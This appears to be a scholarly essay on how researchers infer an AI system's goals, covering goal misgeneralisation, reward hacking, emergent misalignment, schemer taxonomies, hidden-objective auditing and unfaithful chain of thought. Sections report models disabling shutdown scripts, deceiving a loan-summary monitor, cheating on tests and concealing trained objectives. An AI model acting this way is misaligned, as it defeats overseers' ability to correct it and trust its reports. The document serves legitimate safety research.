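A mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To measure how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese without assuming that it is good at getting it, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves each possible level of success. The policy that best predicts this mouse also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They score a prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which here is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting by tossing a coin would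 score ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 for a mouse that always went to the cheese and 0 for one that moved at random.

The measure therefore allows for incompetence, and it gives a score of zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. But it gives the same score to a utility function and its negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it, the same as a mouse that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative when the mouse does worse than chance. That would be reasonable, but it assumes that the mouse is not acting against what it wants.

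One of their experiments shows how a high score can suggest the wrong goal. They used a simulated grid in which an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, then measured policies that were optimal for the enlarged goal. The score for this goal fell as it grew, because more policies would have done well at it by luck. But the score stayed high when they searched for the best-fitting utility function. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so they looked as though they wanted only those, although any goal square would have earned the same reward.

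The measure can also fail to separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse's movements affect its hunger only by determining whether it reaches the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score for reaching the cheese is then at least as high as the score for satisfying hunger. The engineer would need a situation that separated the two, such as one where the cheese doesn't fill the mouse up.

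Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness scores show only how well a formal model fits a system, and don't objectively measure a property of the system. They ask whether a mouse going for a piece of cheese wants that piece or any cheese, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later. Each answer describes a different goal, and there is no obvious end to such questions. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse trying to reach the black hole would then be indistinguishable from one wandering at random.

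MacDermott and colleagues can accept much of this. They say that the score depends heavily on which outcomes one chooses to measure, and that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than the lack of a goal. The black hole is a counterexample to the view that having a goal consists in getting a high score, which is a view they did not claim to hold. The score is also objective once the outcomes are chosen. The mouse's score of 0.19 for cheese in this corridor is a fact about the mouse, just as the distance to a town is a fact once the starting point is fixed.

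The objection is stronger when two goals get equal scores. If all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, the mouse will score just as highly for reaching yellow things as for reaching cheese, and the scores give no reason to call either one the real goal. Painting the cheese blue could separate these two goals, but some other pair would then be tied. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the scores may still be useful in practice, as long as people state the assumptions behind them. For example, an engineer who only needs to know whether her robot will pursue blue parcels doesn't have to settle every other question about its goals.

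### Dogs, language models and pedestrians

An animal's behaviour can also fit more than one explanation, though people seem to attribute goals to animals without this trouble. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that often whines at the door as though it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden when let out. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it whines just as before, that is some evidence for the simpler explanation.

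This test is useful because we already know roughly what the dog wants. Nobody seriously considers that it may hate the garden and always do what it likes least, so the only question is whether it has a belief about its owner's beliefs. But our confidence about its desires comes partly from knowing other dogs, which we expect it to resemble because dogs share ancestors and needs. An observer who knew nothing about the dog's origins would not be entitled to that confidence.

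With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires may be in doubt. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then decided whether to approve them. The rewards favoured some nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. The model might have been planning to deceive the monitor, or just have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about certain people.

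An engineer can vary the situation, as the dog's owner can, for example by telling the model that no monitor will read its summaries. If the model then mentioned nationality openly, that would suggest that its behaviour depended on what it believed about the monitor. It would still be unclear whether the model wanted a high score, wanted something that a high score would get it, or was playing a part it thought the instructions called for. Smith and colleagues think it is an open question whether a model that plays a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone.

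Inferring a goal from behaviour becomes manageable with added assumptions. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers where simulated pedestrians are going, what they like and which places they believe are open. They acknowledge that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, but their pedestrians can have only 24 destinations, in six categories. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences, chooses among the places it believes are open, and takes nearly the shortest route.

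These restrictions make it possible to infer beliefs. If a pedestrian who usually visits a certain café has lately stopped going, the system can treat this as evidence that the pedestrian believes the café is closed. A real person might have grown tired of coffee, but the simulation doesn't allow preferences to change. It also has no pedestrians who are out for the exercise, and if it did, the system would have to assign each of them one of the 24 destinations.

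The system also learned from walks labelled with the pedestrian's actual preferences, beliefs and destination. After training, it predicted destinations better than a system that saw only the current walk. Doering and colleagues do not claim that the system could have identified beliefs and desires from movement alone. They had the labels because their program had given each pedestrian its preferences and beliefs before the walk began.

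## What training history says about a system's goals

Suppose the engineer now gets the complete training records of the warehouse robot that steers towards red parcels. They confirm that it was rewarded only for delivering urgent orders, all of which were wrapped in red. Can she conclude that its goal is to deliver urgent orders?

Reinforcement learning fits Larry Wright's definition well, since it produces behaviour that occurs because of what it tends to bring about. The robot now turns left partly because turning left used to get urgent orders to the door.

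But turning left had several results. It brought the robot to a red parcel, brought an urgent order to the door, made the scanner there register the order, and put a 1 in a file of rewards. These always happened together in training, so they all seem to meet Wright's conditions equally well.

The engineer can try to shorten the list by asking which results would still have earned a reward without the others. Reaching a red parcel that wasn't urgent would have earned nothing, so reaching red parcels seems merely to accompany what was rewarded, as the heart's sound accompanies its pumping. But the same test also rules out delivery. A delivery made while the scanner was broken would have earned nothing, and a scanner fault that recorded an imaginary delivery would have earned the usual reward. Only the 1 in the file is left, and it would be rash to conclude that the robot is trying to put 1s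 in a file. People don't reason this way about hearts, which we say are for pumping even though pumping helped them spread only because it led to more offspring.

The engineer would also be asking what training favoured, but she wants to know what the robot now pursues. No urgent order in training was blue, so the robot was never rewarded for telling urgent orders from red parcels. It may just follow the wrapping, as the plankton follow the light.

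### A coin that was always on the right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this situation on purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The levels varied in other ways, so the agent had to learn to play rather than memorise a few sequences of moves.

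Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is the best-known example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system competently pursues an outcome other than the one its developers intended when it is placed in new conditions. The agent had been rewarded only for touching a coin, so anyone who inferred its goal from its rewards would have been wrong.

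The agent often touched the coin, but apparently by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right, whatever was on the screen, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could account for the difference.

Running to the end of the level still fits more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out whether their agent was heading right or heading for the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was heading right.

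This result is surprising because of how the training worked. One part of the system, the actor, chose the moves, while another, the critic, estimated how much reward was coming, and those estimates guided the changes to the actor. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Although the actor and the critic were trained on the same levels with the same rewards, they had learned to respond to different outcomes, neither of which was the coin.

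### How much variety training needs

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which some of the coins were in random places. Placing just 2 per cent of the coins randomly made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped more. The training examples don't have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to find coins anywhere, although its training coins were spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of each level.

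The engineer should therefore check her records for situations in which the goals she is considering would lead to different behaviour, but no single share of such situations is safe in every case. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share in three maze games about a mouse. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and mice went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10 per cent of the training levels had cheese elsewhere. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and mice went to the cheese instead of the dish once the two were apart in about 1 per cent of the levels.

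They explain why training can fail to correct a mouse that always runs to the corner when only a small share of levels have the cheese elsewhere. If that share is 1 level in 100, the mouse loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward, so training that stops within 1 per cent of the best possible result may never change its behaviour.

How developers choose the training levels also affects what the mouse learns to do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods in which a second program looks for levels where the mouse falls furthest short of the reward it could have got, and trains it on those. For a mouse that runs to the corner, these are the levels with cheese elsewhere, so they make up more and more of its training. When such levels were 1 per cent of the original supply, all of these methods produced mice that went for the cheese, and ordinary training did not. In the third game, which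 involved keys and chests, one version of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it poorly estimated the reward the mouse could have got.

### Which goal it will be

If two goals always coincide in a system's training records, the system may have learned the wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this in general terms but does not establish which goal to expect.

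Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn to pursue outcomes that are easier to learn than the intended one, because those outcomes involve simpler features or occur more often. They rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

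It is hard to predict what a network will learn easily. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to go to a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour seemed to matter more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more. The results differed even though both teams used neural networks that learned to navigate mazes from images, so an engineer would need evidence about systems very like hers.

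Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach objects of a certain shape and colour, some in a single stage and others in two stages with different objects. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs and repeating each choice 100 times. The choices were fairly consistent. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, they used some of the pairs to give each object a score, and the scores correctly predicted the favourite in about 90 per cent of the other pairs.

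They also tried to predict the choices from the training alone. In their model, each shape and each colour has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level, and features that are easier to learn get more of the increase.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fixed level is 4 and shapes get three times as much of any increase as colours. After a first stage with a blue cross as the goal, crosses are worth 3 and blue is worth 1. In the second stage the goal is a red cross. Its shape already makes it worth 3, so its value rises by only 1, with 0.75 going to crosses and 0.25 to red. The agent now values blue four times as much as red, although its most recent rewards were all for red objects. Given a blue ring and a red ring, it would choose the blue one about twice as often as the red one.

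The real agents showed both effects in this example. Values from the first stage persisted, and a feature that appeared in both stages limited how much value a new feature gained. A model that Brown and Young had fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model.

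This is good evidence that a training history can predict goals, at least in small mazes. But the history was informative only because Brown and Young had already watched many similar agents make choices. They also used one kind of network and trained only one agent on each sequence of goals.

### Combining a history with a test

An engineer who knows about similar systems can use a system's training history to make an initial guess about its goal, then revise that guess by testing the system. For example, with an agent that plays a game like CoinRun, she might consider only two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level.

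She knows that the coin was always on the right in training. Of 20 earlier agents with the same kind of training, 4 sought the coin and 16 sought the right-hand end. So before she watches this agent play, she puts the probability that it seeks the coin at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4.

She then watches the agent play 1,000 ordinary levels, with the coin on the right. She applies Bayes's rule, multiplying the odds by the probability of the agent's behaviour if it seeks the coin, divided by the probability of that behaviour if it seeks the end. An agent with either goal would run to the right and finish about 95 per cent of these levels, so she multiplies by 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

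Finally, she puts the coin to the left of the starting point. An agent that seeks coins would go left 90 per cent of the time, and one that seeks the right-hand end would go left by mistake 2 per cent of the time. If the agent goes left, she multiplies the odds that it seeks the coin by 0.90/0.02, or 45. The odds become 45 to 4, and the probability rises to 92 per cent. If it goes right, she multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.98, and the probability falls to about 2 per cent.

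The table compares these results with those for two other starting points. In the middle row, the engineer has no training history and treats the two goals as equally likely. In the bottom row, the coin was often in a random place during training, and 19 of 20 similar agents sought the coin.

| What the engineer knows about training | Probability of coin-seeking at first | After 1,000 ordinary levels | If the agent goes left | If the agent goes right |
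|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin always on the right | 20% | 20% | 92% | 2% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 98% | 9% |
| Coin often in a random place | 95% | 95% | 99.9% | 66% |

The ordinary levels make no difference, and a million more would make none either. The single test makes a large difference in every row except when it confirms what the engineer already believed. If the agent goes left, she will think it probably seeks the coin, whatever its history. If it goes right, its history determines whether she thinks it has the wrong goal or has probably just made a mistake. A second turn to the right would bring the 66 per cent down to about 17, provided mistakes on the two turns would be independent. They would not be if, for example, the agent had trouble seeing anything on its left.

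Enough tests can therefore make up for a missing history, but only when the engineer is choosing among goals she has already thought of. Her test would not distinguish an agent that aims to move right from one that aims to reach the wall. She also assumes that the agent usually does what serves its goal, and the argument about planners and rewards shows that she cannot infer this from behaviour alone.

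Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation with a calculation of this kind, which allows for the system having no goal. In a small grid, the calculated probability that an agent was pursuing something was 0.9999 for one that kept returning to the goal's old position and about 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started in a new place. They concede that reasonable starting probabilities are hard to choose for a more complex environment.

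### Motivations that earn the same reward

A language model might pursue reward for itself or only as a means to something else. In 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a *behavioural selection model* for predicting which motivations training will produce. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, recommends asking which patterns of thinking cause actions in training that lead training to keep those patterns. The patterns that do this best are the most likely to influence what the system does when people use it. This reasoning is like Millikan's account of functions, except that it tries to predict what selection will preserve instead of explaining what it has preserved.

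The post describes three kinds of motivation that could do equally well:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants to survive training and have influence afterwards for its own sake, or wants something closely tied to that, such as reward.
- A *schemer* wants influence because it gives the system power to pursue some long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- A *kludge* is a collection of separate aims that happened to go with reward in training, such as writing in the right answers to particular tests or telling users what they like to hear.

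Suppose a coding model gets a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. If it is a fitness-seeker, it passes the tests to get the reward. If it is a schemer that wants to cover the Sahara with solar panels, it passes them because the developers would otherwise retrain it, which might change that goal. If it is a kludge, it passes them because passing tests is one of its goals. All three would cheat if cheating were the best way to pass.

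In terms of the Bayesian example, the model's behaviour in training leaves the odds between these motivations unchanged. The post argues that the motivations could still lead to very different behaviour later. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, and a schemer might disable oversight. A kludge is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from those it used in training.

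Training history is much more informative about some motivations than others. If a model is a kludge of different motivations, what earned reward is a rough guide to its aims. If it is a schemer whose long-term goal is to build solar panels, selection may explain why it tries to survive training, but the rewards don't indicate that particular goal, because any other long-term goal would have served just as well.

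Because the three motivations can do equally well in training, the behavioural selection model alone is not enough to determine which is most likely. That depends partly on how easily training produces each one. More seriously, the post acknowledges that the model omits a system's own reflection, which may change what the system wants and might even be the main cause of its motivations. The post also predicts that AI systems will keep changing one another's motivations after training, much as human culture changes people's. A goal's origin would then include events that are missing from any training record.

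### Insecure code with an excuse

The circumstances in which a system learned a behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour itself. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Betley and others published in 2025. They fine-tuned language models (trained finished models further) on examples of an assistant that answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of the time when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

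In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly malicious. Someone who saw only the assistant's responses could not have told the two sets of examples apart.

Betley and colleagues suggested that code with hidden flaws is a sign of bad intentions unless the user asked for the flaws. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that fits this suggestion, in which a language model first learns from ordinary text to imitate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, an example of unrequested flaws makes a malicious character more probable, just as turning left made coin-seeking more probable. The relevant history then includes all the text from which the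 model learned about malicious people, before anyone rewarded it for anything.

The experiment is more informative about character than about goals. A model that praises Nazis and gives bad medical advice has changed for the worse, but its answers don't indicate any one outcome it is trying to bring about. The experiment also doesn't support the constitutive claim. The two kinds of model behave differently because their weights now differ, and the difference in their training matters because it explains why the weights differ.

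Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of a stated legitimate purpose more thoroughly with a newer model, GPT-4.1. When they trained it on insecure code requested for such a purpose, it gave almost no malicious answers to ordinary questions. But when they put the same questions in a message about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were malicious. Models trained on secure code gave almost none in either case. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

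In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no malicious answers to a person who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were malicious when the person was bored on a fishing trip. A few questions about fishing would reveal the problem, but an investigator who had not seen the recipes would probably never think to ask them. This supports a modest version of the evidential claim, that investigators can use the training data to decide which questions to ask.

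### Permission to cheat

In late 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a similar contrast in reinforcement learning. Its researchers used real programming tasks from the company's own training and let models learn *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in ways the developers did not intend. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, these models also began to cooperate with malicious people and to commit sabotage.

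The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that presented the hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to training models on examples. It found that models in four settings learned less of a bad behaviour when they were explicitly asked for it during training.

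Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the comparison independently with Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights are public. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. The five models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misbehaviour. When the instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that learned to cheat scored about the same as models that never had.

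Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, did not find the effect when they ran an open version of Anthropic's study in 2026. Their models misbehaved so rarely that the researchers could not tell whether permission helped.

Jose and Stastny also tried permitting reward hacking in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model came to speak well of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack without an instruction permitting it, it misbehaved more than the models that had never seen the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

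Jose and Stastny suspect that the model already associated hacking with bad behaviour and that the documents strengthened this association. Other documents, which linked hacking to judging actions by their consequences, worked as intended, since models that later learned to hack judged actions that way more often. The comparison involves only one model and one set of problems, but it shows that "the developers taught it that hacking is fine" is too vague to predict what the model will do, because that description fits both the instruction and the documents.

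Even an exact record of training may not be enough to establish a system's goals. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any such instruction, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With it, they nearly always did when the question had the same format as in training. An investigator who had read the training records would certainly have tried that instruction, but she would have been less likely to try "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which often had the same effect.

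## Investigating a trained system whose history is partly unknown

An investigator outside the company that built a model can rarely read its training records. She may find a general description of the training, and for some models she can download the weights. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of GPT-OSS-20B but not the training data. Developers also tend to withhold the tasks and scoring programs they used in reinforcement learning, earlier versions of the model, and any account of what went wrong during training.

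She has to rely on other evidence. She can change the model's situation and see whether it acts differently, look for a goal in its internal states, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, or try to get it to reproduce some of its training data. All of these can mislead her, and how badly often depends on the training she knows nothing about.

### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models some simple maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown program and carried on. It did so in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow the shutdown, and much more often without that instruction. One possible explanation is that the model wanted to survive.

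Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model interfered because its instructions were ambiguous, rather than to preserve itself. It had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they reproduced the behaviour with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then added that the model must allow the shutdown even if this left problems unfinished. Gemini stopped interfering, and so did o3 when given the same instruction.

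A model whose main goal was to keep running would have had just as much reason to interfere after the clarification. The result is therefore evidence against a strong survival goal and for the goal the investigators had given the model, which was to finish the problems. The model could still have a weak survival goal that a clear order overrides, or it could have behaved well because the new wording sounded like a test.

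Palisade's researchers replied later that year in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They tested more models and wordings, and found that clearer instructions did make a difference. But Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still sometimes interfered with shutdown after explicit instructions not to, at rates of up to 97 per cent under some conditions. Models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and which models are meant to treat as especially authoritative. This result would be unexpected whether the models wished to survive or were confused about priorities.

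So ambiguity explains some of the resistance, but probably not all of it. The rest could still come from an excessive attachment to the task. Researchers could test this by letting the model finish every problem before announcing the shutdown. If it still interfered with the shutdown, unfinished work could not be the reason.

Changing the wording as a test may change more than the investigator intends. Smith and colleagues found that prompts sometimes seem to alter what a model takes to be true. A model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may then appear to be lying even though its answer matches its new beliefs.

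### Washoe and the swan

In the 1970s a chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned some signs from American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Some researchers thought she had invented a name for swans. She may equally well have signed first about the water and then about the bird, and we can't tell which from one occasion. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had been teaching signs to another chimpanzee, Nim, reviewed video recordings and reported in 1979 that much of Nim's signing imitated what his teachers had just signed.

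Christopher Summerfield and others argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals has the same faults as earlier research on whether apes could learn language. In both fields, they think, researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing for. A transcript in which a model disables a shutdown program is striking partly because it resembles stories about machines that fear death. Palisade's figure of 7 in 100 is better evidence than an anecdote because it is a frequency, but researchers had to compare results under differently worded instructions to see what it might mean.

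The comparison with apes is imperfect, because a language model is easier to test than an ape but its words are harder to interpret. Nobody could show Washoe the same swan a thousand times and wipe her memory each time, but an investigator can do roughly that with a language model. A language model has also learned from millions of human descriptions of wanting things, which Washoe had never read, so it can produce the words of a person with a motive more easily than any chimpanzee could, whether or not it has the motive.

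### Four teams and a concealed objective

A method of finding goals is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic avoided this problem by giving a model a goal and asking other people to find it.

In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", researchers tried to make a model pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a system's replies during training. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and finally to conceal what it was doing. The model also exploited errors it had only read about. This is good evidence of a single goal, since separately rewarded tricks would not have extended to the new cases.

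Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks's group had trained it. Three of them had its weights and training data, and the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. The first three found the objective and the fourth did not, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The successful teams' methods included studying the model's internal states, using prompts designed to make it reveal the objective, and searching the training data.

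This result supports the evidential claim less strongly than it seems to, because access to the weights came with access to the data, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Only four teams took part. The data also included documents describing the errors, so a team that searched it was close to reading the answer. A developer who accidentally taught a model a bad goal would have no such documents.

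### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and each can play only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as withholding information from users who might harm animals, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Some models learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. All the models were then trained not to confess.

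The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

| Investigator's method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
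| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's replies for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The two best tools work partly by recovering traces of the training data. One of them has a model write the user's side of a conversation. When the investigator used it on the models that praised Anthropic's researchers, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the models treated staff of different companies, which it had rarely tried before. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

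A model's own text is not a record of its training, though. The model might write about Anthropic because many web pages do. The recovered text suggested a good hypothesis, but the investigator still had to test it. Training data would have been useful in the same limited way to someone investigating the model trained on poisoned fish recipes.

The investigator did worse with the honesty tool than with no tool. The tool changes a model's internal activity by adding a pattern that researchers have associated with honest answers, but it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. The investigator also misread good evidence. Summaries of conversations with one model plainly described its growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook this for flattery and gave the wrong answer.

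The investigator's success rate varied widely with how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned from documents. It succeeded in only 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the more effective training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

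This matters most when an investigator finds nothing. Suppose she thinks it as likely as not that a model has a hidden behaviour, and her method never raises a false alarm. If the method catches 87 per cent of such behaviours, as the best tool did in the easiest group, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50 per cent to about 12, by the rule used for the coin-seeking agent. If it catches 22 per cent, the probability falls only to 44. She needs to know something about the training to judge which detection rate applies.

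The success rates need some care, because ten guesses is a generous allowance and the models may differ in how much hidden behaviour there is to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all the models in their main set showed the intended behaviours more strongly than the original model, but this is a weaker requirement.

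Most of the 14 behaviours are also not goals. A model can become more cheerful as a conversation goes on without trying to achieve anything. A better test of whether investigators can find goals would use more models like the one the four teams examined, where the investigator has to work out what several odd habits have in common.

### A map inside a language model

An investigator who has the weights can look for goals in the system's internal states, where Okasha thought they should be. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared what GPT-OSS-20B did with what they could read from its internal states. They gave the model a square grid drawn in text, showing walls, its position and a goal square, and asked it to move one step at a time.

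The model chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made little difference to its performance. A system that habitually moved up and to the right would have done much worse on some of these versions, so this result is good evidence that the goal square was guiding the model's moves.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the key, now useless, in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its bad moves took it closer to the key. In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

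Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it against the training text. They could check part of it by keeping the letter K on the grid but telling the model that K stands for a pebble. If the model stopped making detours to reach the K, its associations with keys would be the likely cause of the detours, wherever it had learned them.

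The researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to work out what each square contained from the model's internal activity. The probe correctly identified 70 to 76 per cent of the squares. It recovered walls poorly, but its best guess for the goal's position was on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues could then check whether the model's mistakes made sense given the map of the grid that the probe had recovered. A person who walks the wrong way to the station may be confused about where it is and still want to get there. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal.

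The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Overall, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the recovered map, so the map of its supposed beliefs predicted its moves less well than the real grid did. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, the recovered maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as right. Even with only one position each for the model and the goal, a random move on an open grid has a fair chance of being right, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

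They also trained probes to predict the model's next moves. After the model had written out its reasoning, the best probe got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got five moves in a row right 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the model's activity carried some information about a plan, mostly about the next step.

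A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the map affected the model's choices, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with what it would have been if the model or the goal had been elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect on the choices. The choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. The map they read may therefore have been a by-product, like the sound of the heart, while something else determined the model's choices.

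This method is also limited as a way of finding hidden goals because researchers must already know what to train the probe to look for. Arghal and colleagues knew because they had told the model where to go. Someone who suspects that a model has a goal, but has no idea what it is, can't label the examples that a probe needs.

### Reasons that a model writes down

Many language models now write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act. Reading it is the easiest way to find out why a model did something, but the reasons it gives may not be what caused its choice, just as shoppers asked why they chose a pair of stockings may give reasons that didn't affect their choice.

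In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the change. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. These models are old, but the general lesson is that a motive's absence from a model's reasoning is weak evidence that the motive played no part.

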